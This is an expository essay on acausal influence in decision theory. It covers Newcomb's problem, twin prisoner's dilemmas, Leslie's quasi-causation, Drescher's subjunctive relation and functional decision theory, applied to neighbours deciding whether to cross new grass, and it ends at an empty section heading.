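# Acausal influence on people who reason causally

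## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and the question about other people

A choice usually matters through its effects, but it can also be correlated with something it does not cause, such as a prediction somebody made yesterday or the decision of a like-minded person in another room. Some decision theorists count such links as reasons for acting, and some call them acausal influence. A further question is whether this influence could extend to people who reject the idea or have never heard of it.

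A reader of the online forum LessWrong put that question in terms of a lawn, commenting on Shulman's (2010) post about voting, *Politics as Charity*. An apartment block has new grass in its front yard, and the shortest route crosses it. The grass will survive if a couple of people walk over it but will die if everyone does. One resident has read about acausal decision theories, decides to follow one, and keeps off. The neighbours have never heard of these theories. Do they keep off too, because they decide about grass in roughly the way the resident does, or does their ignorance of the theory break the link between their decisions and the resident's?

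In the post, Shulman describes Jane, who weighs only what her acts cause. A proposed dairy tariff would cost her $20,000, and she puts her chance of casting the deciding vote against it at one in a million. Her vote is worth two cents to her, far less than the hour it takes. Several commenters objected that other people weigh the same considerations, so her decision is correlated with theirs. If a thousand extra votes against the tariff came with hers, the two cents would become about $20. But it also matters whose decisions are correlated with hers, because the extra votes would cancel out if her decision to turn out were equally correlated with those of the dairy farmers' supporters.

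The lawn is a commons with a threshold, a structure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes: each person can give something up, and everyone benefits once enough people have done so. Suppose that the block has a hundred residents and that the grass can survive five walkers. One resident's walk then decides the fate of the lawn only if exactly five others cross. With fewer, the grass lives anyway, and with more, it dies anyway. Nobody knows in advance how many others will cross, and exactly five is unlikely, so a resident who weighs only effects will usually find it better to walk across. In a large group, as the entry puts it, walking "almost dominates" keeping off. Now suppose that thirty neighbours choose as the resident does. The comparison is then between all thirty-one walking and none of them walking, and that difference is far more likely to settle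 whether the grass lives.

The resident's reasoning works only if other people's choices are, at least probably, correlated with the resident's own. Parents who ask a child "What if everyone did that?" don't need this assumption, because their point is fairness, and they can ask even when nobody will copy the child. One commenter nevertheless wondered whether the two come to the same thing.

### Newcomb's problem

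Newcomb's problem is the standard case for testing theories about such links. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed what you will do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She has gone, and nothing you do now will change what the boxes contain.

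| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories imply opposite choices here. Under both, the right choice maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

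Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome. For each state of the world, you take the probability of that state given that you perform the act, multiply it by the value of performing the act in that state, and add up the results:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is the act, S runs over the possible states, u(A, S) is the value of doing A when S holds, and P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A. With dollars standing for value, the two options come out as follows:

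- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. One way to write it replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a statement about what would happen:

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A, S)

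The expression A > S means "if you were to do A, then S would hold". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed this formula in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print six years later. Other causal theorists avoid such statements by including the causal facts in the description of the states, and they get the same result in Newcomb's problem.

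Your act comes after the prediction and does not cause it. The probability that the million would be there if you took one box is therefore the same as the probability that it would be there if you took both. Call that probability f:

- One box: f × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: f × $1,001,000 + (1 − f) × $1,000 = f × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever f is, so a causal reasoner does not have to estimate f to choose. Even one who feels sure that the million is there will take the extra thousand.

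In most decisions the two formulas agree. Studying for an exam, for example, raises the chance of passing, and both formulas count that fact in the same way. The formulas can disagree when an act is evidence for a state without helping to bring it about. A coin of unknown bias gives a simple example of such evidence. If it lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, but the first toss does not affect the second.

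EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is much less than 99% reliable. If the predictor is right with probability r, whichever choice you make, the expected value of taking one box is r × $1,000,000 and that of taking both is (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One box has the higher expected value if r exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the $1,000,000 prize is a thousand times the sure gain. This matters for the lawn, where nobody supposes that one resident's choice reveals a neighbour's with anything like 99% reliability. A weak link can still make a large difference to an evidential calculation if enough depends on it or if it holds for enough people.

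Both sides agree that people who take one box usually leave richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also agree that it would be wise to become disposed to take one box before the prediction, since the disposition would then help cause the million to be there, but they deny that taking one box is rational once the contents are settled. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this defence, arguing that the problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent arrives at it. The two sides accept the same arithmetic but disagree about what a person may hold fixed while considering alternatives.

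A third family, the logical decision theories, draws that line elsewhere. It includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010), Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009), and the functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent following one of these theories chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure is run. If one working calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, another will too, though neither acts on the other. Similarly, a good predictor has a model of the agent's procedure, so an agent who imagines the procedure giving a different answer should also imagine a different prediction. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both $11,000, as in EDT, but the reasoning relies on the prediction depending on the procedure, not merely correlating with the choice. Whether such a dependence exists is obvious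 for two calculators but not for a neighbour hurrying to work. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no method for working out from observation which things depend on the procedure, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's problem has one person making a choice and another who has already responded to it. The lawn has many people making the same kind of choice, and the prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of that. Two players choose, separately and without communicating, whether to cooperate or to defect. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, analyses the game alongside Newcomb's problem, as a paradox about self-interest and altruism. The following payoffs make the conflict stark:

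| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 99 for you, 99 for the other | 0 for you, 100 for the other |
| You defect | 100 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of the four payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff (100), followed by mutual cooperation (99), mutual defection (1), and cooperating against a defector (0). Your payoff depends far more on the other player's choice than on your own. Defecting gains you only 1 point whatever the other player does, whereas their cooperation gains you 99 points whether you cooperate or defect.

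In this version of the game, the players meet only once and know it. This rules out the familiar causal reasons for cooperating, such as earning a reputation or avoiding retaliation in the next round. If a player who cares only about their own payoff still has a reason to cooperate, it has to come from some other connection between the two choices.

Philosophers link the players' choices by making the players psychological twins, who think alike and know it. Your cooperating is then strong evidence that your twin cooperates, even though the two of you have no contact. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Your twin's cooperation corresponds to the million, and the extra point you get by defecting corresponds to the thousand. Lewis argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. From here on, a Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which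 your choice is correlated with something that matters to you but does not cause it.

The lawn differs from both models in what connects the people. Newcomb's predictor studies the chooser, so her guess reflects all of the chooser's reasoning, including any about decision theory. The twin goes through the same reasoning as the chooser. The neighbours do not predict what the resident will do, and they have never considered the argument that persuaded the resident to keep off the grass. They resemble the resident in more ordinary ways. They use the same path, have similar habits, and share a similar dislike of mud and dead lawns. They are causal reasoners in a broad sense, which covers people who decide by CDT and people who have never considered any dependence except causal dependence. The resident is an acausal reasoner, someone who counts non-causal dependence between choices as a reason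 for acting.

### Three questions

Several claims about such cases are easy to confuse. In *The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a lifelong non-voter imagines people elsewhere who share the writer's dispositions and reason in much the same way. The writer grants having no causal influence over them, but adds that from an evidential perspective "I can affect their behavior by changing my own", and resolves to vote. Within a few sentences, the essay moves from the claim that these people are like the writer to the claim that the writer can affect them, and then to the claim that this is a reason to vote. A reader could accept the first claim and reject either of the others.

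Whether the choices are correlated is a question of fact about the people concerned. For the lawn, the question is whether a neighbour is more likely to keep off given that the resident keeps off than given that the resident walks across, and by how much. An observer could collect evidence on this by studying many lawns, without holding any view about decision theory. The answer may also depend on how the observer describes the resident's choice. The neighbours' choices might be correlated with "keeps off new grass" but only very weakly with "keeps off new grass after reading about acausal decision theory".

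The correlation may not be influence, because something can be evidence for another person's act without making any difference to it. A standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case due to Brian Skyrms, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers in that world have more cancer, but a smoker who gave up would be no safer. For acausal influence to exist, the neighbour's act would have to be different if the resident's were, even though the resident's act does not cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a predictor's guess depends on the agent's choice in this way, but that a lesion does not. Causal decision theorists also ask what "would be different if" the agent chose otherwise, and conclude that neither the guess nor the lesion would be. More data about how often people's choices match would not settle that disagreement,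 because both sides can accept the data.

An evidential decision theorist can say that the correlation alone gives someone a reason to act, without calling it influence. The simplest version of evidential decision theory therefore recommends not smoking in the lesion case, which many philosophers count against the theory and some of its defenders try to avoid. Followers of the logical theories look for dependence on their decision procedure and disregard correlations that lack it. A causal decision theorist may be confident that the neighbours will do the same as the resident and still see no reason for anyone, including the neighbours, to take the long way round. Even if the neighbours' choices do correlate with the resident's, they may not have noticed or care, and each of them may keep off the grass just to avoid wet shoes.

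## What it could mean to influence someone without causing anything

If one resident's choice can influence the neighbours without causing anything, their acts must be related in a way that is more than correlation but less than causation. Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed several candidates for this relation. They are easiest to compare in cases that are much simpler than the lawn and in which nobody has to guess how alike two people are.

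### Evidence and the smoking lesion

An event A is evidence for an event B if learning that A happened should make you more confident that B did, which means that P(B | A) is greater than P(B | not A). If A makes B more likely in this sense, B also makes A more likely. A and B need no other connection, and the smoking lesion problem shows that bringing about A may give someone little control over B even when A is evidence for B.

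Yudkowsky and Soares put figures on that case. The lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while people without it run a 1% risk. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. To make the correlation as strong as possible, suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The evidential formula then gives:

- Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
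- Smoke: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but refraining from smoking would not protect anyone from cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by imagining that a causal reasoner can commit herself in advance. Before the predictor makes her prediction, the reasoner would gladly commit to taking one box. But she would turn down a commitment not to smoke, even one that took effect before the cancer spread, because it would not affect the lesion.

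Evidence also depends on what a person already knows. An agent who has noticed how much she loves smoking may learn nothing more about whether she has the arterial lesion by lighting a cigarette. In that case, knowing that she loves smoking *screens off* the correlation between smoking and the lesion.

### The double in the mirror

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, describes a traveller who crosses a plain and comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He reaches out and touches flesh. The universe is symmetrical and fully deterministic, and he is facing a double, a perfect replica except that left and right are reversed. When the traveller kills a bird with a stone, the double kills another.

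The traveller causes only one of these deaths, because the double throws the second stone. Likewise, if the traveller sees a snake creeping up on the double, he runs because another snake must be creeping up on him, and the double runs out of his own fear. But the traveller can make it certain that a stone will fly in the other half of the universe just by deciding to throw one in his. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He means that if the traveller were to throw, the double would have to throw too, which is a stronger claim than that the traveller can be confident about the double.

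Unlike causation, quasi-causation is reciprocal, so the double also quasi-causes the traveller's throw. It can also run backwards in time, from a person to an earlier replica of that person. An event can have both ordinary causes and quasi-causes. The double's own earlier states cause his throw, and the traveller quasi-causes it. Quasi-causation also comes in degrees. Leslie imagines a computer replica that matches him only 92% of the time because of irregular voltage, and sees no reason to treat it differently from one that errs as often because the model is crude. He uses this argument to extend the idea to ordinary people who are only somewhat alike.

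Leslie also sets limits on quasi-causation. Two people may act alike for quite different reasons, as when both swallow twenty aspirins, one hoping for a cure and the other hoping to die. Neither quasi-causes the other's act, because the match doesn't come from any similarity in their natures. Quasi-causation also doesn't extend to the causes of behaviour. If genes incline identical twins to smoke, one twin's smoking can quasi-cause the other's. But if the same genes cause a disease, nobody quasi-causes the genes or the disease by smoking.

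This second limit gives the right answer about the lesion, but it is hard to derive from the idea of a guarantee. In the symmetrical universe, the traveller's throw guarantees that the double throws. It equally guarantees that the double's brain was, a moment earlier, in a state that leads to throwing. Leslie counts the first guarantee as quasi-causation but would have to exclude the second, so quasi-causation must involve more than a guarantee.

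Leslie borrows a more everyday case from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. Lamb fetched the same price at two auctions because supply and demand stood in the same relation at both. "Because" is the right word in ordinary English, although neither price caused the other. Leslie is willing to speak of quasi-causation even between two similar marbles that bounce to similar heights, but he admits that we learn nothing new from such talk. The auctions also show that two things can match without giving anyone control. If a bidder at one auction offers double the going rate, the price there may jump, but the price at the other won't, because the bid has ended the similarity in demand that kept the prices equal.

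### The raised hand

Leslie's relation always connects a thing to its replicas, but Drescher describes one that needs no replica. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he supposes that the universe is deterministic and defines a property, P, which the universe has at a given moment if the laws of physics lead from its state at that moment to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If, on a whim, he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he only has to raise his hand. If he would prefer it to have lacked P, he keeps his hand down.

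Drescher claims that people sometimes have a choice about the past, even though they don't change it or cause anything in it. He explains this with a virtual world in which a computer program fixes everything that will ever happen. An agent in that world can move one way and reach some fruit, or the other way and fall off a cliff. It works out what would be true if it made each move, and takes the better one. The agent never changes what the program determined at the start, but it gets the fruit as a consequence of its choosing. An agent that gave up choosing because everything was settled would do worse. For Drescher, having a choice about an outcome means that the outcome follows from a process of this kind. The agent has a choice about its future without changing it, so being unable to change the past is no reason to deny that people sometimes have a choice about it.

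The process relies on what Drescher calls the "would be-if" or subjunctive relation, which holds between an act and whatever would be so if the agent performed it. He thinks it holds between raising his hand and P just as it does between an agent's step and the fruit. Someone who wanted P to hold but kept their hand down because the past is past would be making the fatalist's mistake. A commenter on the transcript thought that Drescher still conceded too much to the fatalist. Determinism rules out the combination of these laws, this earlier state and a different act, but it doesn't follow that the different act is impossible by itself.

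*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) makes the example more concrete. Someone copies a deterministic program on Monday and locks the copy away. On Friday the original program makes a choice. Anyone who then runs the copy on the same inputs will see it make the same choice. What the copy would do was already a fact on Monday, yet the program decides on Friday what that fact will always have been. Carlsmith contrasts this with changing the contents of a fridge from milk one day to juice the next, since nothing about Monday changes in that way. He still thinks the program controls what the copy does, in the sense of control that matters for deciding.

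P is unusual, however, because Drescher defined it in terms of his own act, so the two always go together. Determinism doesn't guarantee this for most facts about the past. If a smoker had refrained, something earlier would have been different, but it might have been a passing mood rather than the lesion. The raised-hand example shows that some facts about the past must vary with the act, but it doesn't give a general rule for identifying them.

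### Two outputs of one computation

Yudkowsky and Soares offer such a rule. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function. They call this "subjunctive dependence", but "logical dependence" is a safer name, because it keeps their relation apart from Drescher's. In one of their examples, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. What she writes depends on the output, because she would have written something else if the calculator had displayed something else. This dependence is also causal, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of their relation. The calculator might also happen to be the same colour as another one in Tokyo, say pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so neither colour depends on the other.

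Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that a common physical cause, such as a shared factory, doesn't fully explain why two calculators give matching outputs. Suppose one calculator is on Mars and another is on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You know the exact physical state of each but haven't done the multiplication yourself. By the usual rules for causal diagrams, your knowledge of their physical states should leave no correlation between the two displays. But if somebody tells you that the display on Mars reads 56,088, you will expect the same on Venus, even before light could travel from one to the other, because you have learned the answer to the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore adds the answer to the diagram as a point on which both displays depend. He treats the output of an agent's own decision procedure in the same way.

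The lesion does not depend on the smoker's choice in this way, because it does not compute anyone's decision. The double's brain does compute the traveller's decision, so the double's throw depends on the same procedure. The case of the raised hand is less clear. Nothing in the universe a billion years ago was working out Drescher's choice, but to find out whether that universe had P, one would have to calculate how it develops under the laws, and that calculation includes his choice. P therefore arguably depends on his decision procedure, while the position of any particular atom at the time does not.

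The verdicts on the four cases are as follows. In none of them does the act cause the other event.

| | Evidence | Quasi-causing | Drescher's subjunctive relation | Logical dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller's throw and the double's | Yes | Yes, perfectly | Yes | Yes, since both brains run one procedure |
| The raised hand and P | Yes | No, since there is no replica | Yes | Arguably |
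| A high bid at one auction and the price at the other | Little or none | No, although the matching prices count in a loose sense | No | No, since the bid alters an input at only one auction |
| Smoking and the lesion | Yes, unless a known craving screens it off | No | Determinism alone does not settle it | No |

Even where logical dependence holds, it is not obvious that one person influences the other. Carlsmith is willing to say that you control your copy. Soares, in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, replies that in most cases the shared procedure controls both parties and neither controls the other. He asks Carlsmith to imagine the two of them playing a simple game in which they do the same short calculation and act on it. Their moves would match. But if they each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, and won a bonus for drawing the same one, they would probably fail,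 because the drawing would involve everything that makes them different people. Soares accepts that you control the other party only when the two of you are exact copies, and there he thinks "you" refers to both. Carlsmith answers that the dispute might be about the best way to talk. In Soares's terms, the resident cannot control a neighbour, but some rule about grass might govern them both.

### Drawing a shared rule

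*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how to put such a rule into a diagram. An ordinary causal graph has a point, or node, for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. For Newcomb's problem, the variables are the decision D, the prediction and the payoff U. The decision and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff, but there is no arrow between them.

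A mechanised graph adds a second layer of nodes. Each variable gets a node for the mechanism that fixes how it responds to its causes, and for a decision this mechanism is the agent's decision rule. Call the rule R. One arrow runs from R to the decision. Another runs from R to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor bases her prediction on how the agent is disposed to choose. The rule now stands behind both events, and the decision theories differ in which node they work on and what they do to it:

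- An evidential reasoner calculates E[U | D = d], the average payoff given the decision. Taking one box is a sign of a one-boxing rule, which is in turn a sign that the predictor put in the million.
- A causal reasoner calculates E[U | do(D = d)]. The term "do" stands for an intervention, which sets the decision from outside and cuts the arrow from R. The decision then reveals nothing about the rule or the prediction.
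- A functional decision theorist calculates E[U | do(R = r)]. This sets the rule itself, and both the decision and the prediction follow from it.

The prisoner's dilemma between twins also raises the question of what it would mean to set the rule. Suppose that both players are programs with the same source code, and that the code determines each player's rule when it compiles. On a physical reading, intervening on your rule means changing the result of compiling the code in your own machine. Your twin's rule stays the same, because your intervention doesn't change the shared code that causes both rules. On a logical reading, intervening means supposing that the code compiles differently wherever anybody runs it. An arrow then leads from your rule to your twin's, and from there to your twin's decision. An agent who chooses the best rule will therefore still defect on the physical reading,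 and will cooperate only on the logical one. The arrow points one way because the graph is drawn from one player's point of view. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the twins' rules could instead be drawn as causing each other, which would be closer to Leslie's reciprocal relation.

The logical reading is also the hardest to apply. An evidential reasoner can learn the probabilities she needs by watching similar agents make the same decision, and a causal reasoner can run an experiment that randomly assigns acts to such agents. No comparable method exists for the logical reading, a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares concede in their own theory. MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by conditioning on the rule instead of intervening on it, which requires only observed correlations. As far as they can tell, this would change the recommendation only in problems such as the smoking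 lesion, which philosophers consider "questionably well-defined". If they are right, a person could act on a shared rule without deciding whether the link counts as influence.

### Is there anything between correlation and causation?

"Acausal influence" is a contradiction on a well-known theory of causation, which Lewis proposed in *Causation As Influence*. As Schaffer summarises it in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, one event influences another, roughly, when small changes to the first would go with large changes in the second, and one event causes another when a chain of one or more links of influence connects them. An event therefore causes whatever it influences. Schaffer rejects the theory, but it shows that "influence" is not a neutral word. Leslie chose his own term with this in mind. Nozick had written that Newcomb's problem involves only an illusion of influence, and Leslie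 replied that a fake diamond is not a diamond, but it is a real fake and can be good for something.

Other critics accept that there is a link and conclude that it must be causal. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, the philosopher Huw Price holds that if you believe the contents of the box depend evidentially on your choice, you must also believe they depend on it causally. A 2009 review of Drescher's book described the subjunctive relation as "intermediate between a causal relation and a correlation". The reviewer could not see why it should count as more than a correlation unless it was causation, and preferred to say that taking one box causes the money to be there.

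Wei Dai also wrote that he could not make sense of the subjunctive relation, and worried that nobody else seemed to have done so. Yudkowsky agreed that Drescher had made partial progress towards a solution but had not presented anything well defined. Drescher himself had called his arguments intuitive in his talk, and had said that a fully convincing case would need a theory of the "would be-if" relation, which he had not given. He later told Dai that he considered the approach in his book inadequate.

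Yudkowsky and Soares have a more exact definition, but it leads to another problem. A procedure has only one possible output for a given input, so imagining a different output means imagining something impossible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that mathematicians make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they then accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If functional decision theory recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would then be empty, but it would also hold a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation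 is probably a contradiction. This is a fair reply for someone who doesn't yet know what their procedure will output. It helps less once they know, because they then have to suppose something they can see is impossible.

Schwarz also objects to the claim about what would happen. Suppose the box for the million is in fact empty. He says that, by the normal rules of English, it is then true that you would find it empty if you took it alone. To say that you would find a million requires a *backtracking* reading, in which we imagine the act and then adjust the past to fit. He accepts that this reading may be available when the predictor is highly reliable, but thinks the ordinary reading is much more natural when she is less reliable.

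People disagree about the traveller because they choose between the same two readings. Suppose he did not throw. If he had, would his double have thrown too? If you hold the symmetry of the universe fixed, the earlier state of both halves would have been different, and the double would also have thrown. If you hold everything fixed except the traveller's act and its effects, the symmetry breaks and the double does not throw. Leslie finds the second reading perverse, since the traveller has every reason to think the symmetry will hold. A causal decision theorist thinks we have to use it, because the traveller's act has no effect on the double.

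No symmetry guarantees that the resident and the neighbours will decide alike, and nobody has shown that they use the same decision procedure. At best, their procedures are somewhat similar. Yudkowsky listed "uncertainly correlated" procedures among the gaps in his own theory, and two people who each glance at the grass and decide whether to cross it are an example of this.

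## The argument that similar people will choose as you do

The case for thinking that the resident influences the neighbours starts from perfect likeness and works down to the ordinary kind. It has four premises:

1. An exact replica of you will do what you do, and that gives you a reason to cooperate with it.
2. Replication comes in degrees, and a weak degree can be reason enough.
3. Another person who faces the same decision as you is an imperfect replica of you.
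4. How alike two people are does not depend on which theory of choice either of them holds.

If all four are true, your choice influences other people in your position, even if they reason causally, in whatever sense it influences a replica. Leslie comes closest to making the whole argument. He took its middle steps from Lewis, who accepted them but thought that you have no reason to cooperate even with an exact replica.

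### From exact replicas to poor ones

Leslie imagines playing a prisoner's dilemma against a computer model of himself, which appears on a screen that looks like a mirror. Each has a button marked CONFESS and another marked DON'T. If both confess, Leslie gains a thousand minutes of freedom, and if neither does, he gains a million. If he alone confesses, he gets the million and the thousand, and if only the model confesses, he gets nothing. He bites his tongue, waves his arms, pretends to blow his nose and then lunges for a button. The model matches every move, so he decides to press DON'T.

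The obvious objection is that confessing gains Leslie a thousand minutes whatever the replica does. Leslie answers by replacing the computer with an actor who watches him and tries to copy him. When Leslie presses a button, he now causes the actor to press the same one, apart from occasional slips. In a table of the four outcomes, confessing still comes out a thousand minutes ahead in each column. But it would be foolish to confess on those grounds, because Leslie's choice largely determines which column he is in. He concludes that such tables mislead whenever two choices are connected, and he thinks quasi-causation is enough of a connection. A causal decision theorist can accept the point about the actor and reject it for the replica, since only the actor responds to what Leslie does. Lewis would defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be".

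Nobody meets an exact replica in daily life, so it matters how much likeness is enough. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 99, 1, 100 and 0. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates given that you do, and q the probability that they cooperate given that you defect. By the evidential formula, the two options are worth:

- Cooperate: 99p + 0 × (1 − p) = 99p
- Defect: 100q + 1 × (1 − q) = 99q + 1

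Cooperating is worth more when p − q, the *conditional difference*, is greater than 1/99, or about 0.0101. The conditional difference is 1 for an exact replica and 0 for someone whose choice is uncorrelated with yours.

Under the evidential formula, whether you should cooperate depends only on how much more likely the other player is to cooperate given that you cooperate than given that you defect, not on how likely they are to cooperate overall. Suppose the probabilities are 0.03 if you cooperate and 0.01 if you defect. Cooperating is then worth 2.97 points and defecting 1.99, so by this formula you should cooperate even though the other player will almost certainly defect.

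With payoffs of a million and a thousand, the same steps give a threshold of 0.001 for p − q. Lewis states this condition in terms of reliability, which he calculates as the average of the probability of a match given that you cooperate (p) and the probability of a match given that you defect (1 − q). This average is (1 + p − q)/2, which exceeds 0.5005, the threshold in Newcomb's problem, exactly when p − q exceeds 0.001.

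Leslie says that he could have good grounds for pressing DON'T even if the actor made mistakes 49% of the time, and he treats imperfect replicas in the same way. If a replica errs 49% of the time whichever button Leslie presses, p is 0.51 and q is 0.49, so DON'T is still worth more, at 510,000 minutes against 491,000 for CONFESS. The difference between p and q is 0.02, which is twenty times the threshold for his payoffs and about twice the threshold of 1/99 in the other game.

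Nozick assumed that everyone would take both boxes if Newcomb's predictor were right only 60% of the time. Leslie replies that he certainly would not. At that reliability, the evidential formula values one box at $600,000 and both at $401,000. Leslie also imagines a dilemma in which confessing adds just one minute to the million. Any difference above one in a million in the conditional probabilities is then enough to favour not confessing, and he thinks it would be "science fiction" to deny that people could be even that similar.

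As in Newcomb's problem, lopsided payoffs keep these thresholds low. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023) gives an example with a much higher threshold, in which the opaque box may hold $1,100 and the sure gain is $1,000. The predictor must then be more than 95.45% reliable, which corresponds to a conditional difference of about 0.91. The threshold for the lawn depends on how much a resident values the grass compared with a shorter walk, so it isn't necessarily low.

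Voting is a case in which a weak link holds for many people. Suppose that each of two million supporters of your party is 0.001 percentage points more likely to vote given that you do. You should then expect twenty more votes from them if you vote than if you stay at home. Leslie thinks links between voters could be this strong, but he gives no measurements.

### Is another person a replica?

To get from replicas to people, Lewis redescribes the prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already shown that the payoffs of the dilemma are a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's. In Lewis's telling, each of two people may take $1,000 or decline it, and anyone who declines brings the other person a million. You therefore get your million if and only if the other person declines. In Newcomb's problem, you get it if and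 only if the predictor expects you to leave the thousand. Lewis closes the gap in four steps:

- The prediction does not have to come first. It could come during or after your choice, as long as your choice has no effect on it.
- Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that some process goes on whose result could support one, and that your million depends on the result.
- One such process is to put a replica of you in the same predicament and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, a small working model or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it could be a poor one.
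- The replica that is easiest to find is another person in the same predicament, such as your fellow prisoner.

Lewis adds in a note that your fellow prisoner may be too unlike you, or that both of you may tend to choose at random. In those cases the evidential and causal formulas both recommend defecting. His argument shows that another person can serve as the predictor, but it gives no evidence that actual people do so well enough. Lewis offers only his estimate that a fellow prisoner "might well be reliable enough".

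Sobel (1991) argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. In an earlier paper, which Badici discusses in detail, Sobel pointed out that two players can be almost certain to match without either choice being evidence for the other. Suppose that each player is 99% likely to defect, for reasons of their own. They will match about 98% of the time, but the other player's probability of cooperating is 0.01 whatever you do, so the conditional difference is zero. Badici accepts that such cases exist but denies that they refute Lewis, because Lewis had in mind players who reason alike, not players who merely happen to decide alike. Lewis's average also gives the right result here, since it comes to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

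Sobel's example counts more against a careless reading of Leslie's percentages. A replica that errs 49% of the time gives you a reason to cooperate if it errs that often whichever choice you make, but an overall rate of agreement is not enough. If everyone in the block has always cut across the grass, their choices match perfectly, but you can't tell from this record what the others do when one of them keeps off.

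José Luis Bermúdez makes a stronger objection, which Badici also reports. He argues that a prisoner's dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if the players are highly confident that they simulate each other well. But such players cannot take seriously the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, and somebody who rules out two of the four outcomes is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Céspedes (2013) argues in *There are replicas and replicas* that this reasoning is unsound. Badici replies that Lewis never required high confidence. Players barely above the 0.5005 threshold expect to choose differently almost half the time, so all four outcomes remain possible. Bermúdez's objection is stronger when the players are exact replicas, but no neighbour is close to being one.

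Bermúdez also objects that the prisoner's dilemma has two players who must each think about what the other will choose, whereas in Newcomb's problem only one party really chooses. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, adds that the predictor has no selfish interest in the outcome and nothing obvious to gain from cooperation. Badici replies that the predictor does make a choice and has a preference, since she wants to be right. For a player using the evidential formula, it doesn't matter who is correct, because the other party's motives enter the calculation only through p and q. Those motives could still affect how large p and q are, since a predictor is trying to match you, while a fellow prisoner is thinking about their own sentence and has their own view of what is rational.

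Lewis thought prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life", and Woodward mainly objects to how Lewis uses this claim. The common dilemmas, such as disputes over trade barriers, prices, arsenals and shared pasture, recur, often between the same parties. Even Newcomb's problem, as Nozick tells it, is the last of a series, because the predictor has a record of earlier successes. Over a long series, taking one box every time earns more than taking both every time if the predictor does slightly better than chance. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, also distinguishes repeated problems from single ones, concluding that one should take one box if the problem recurs indefinitely and both if it arises only once.

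This doesn't undermine Lewis's link between the two problems when each arises only once, but it does make everyday cooperation hard to interpret. Neighbours who meet on the path every day can see who walks round the grass and respond the next morning. If they all come to walk round it, ordinary causal influence may fully explain why.

### Superrationality

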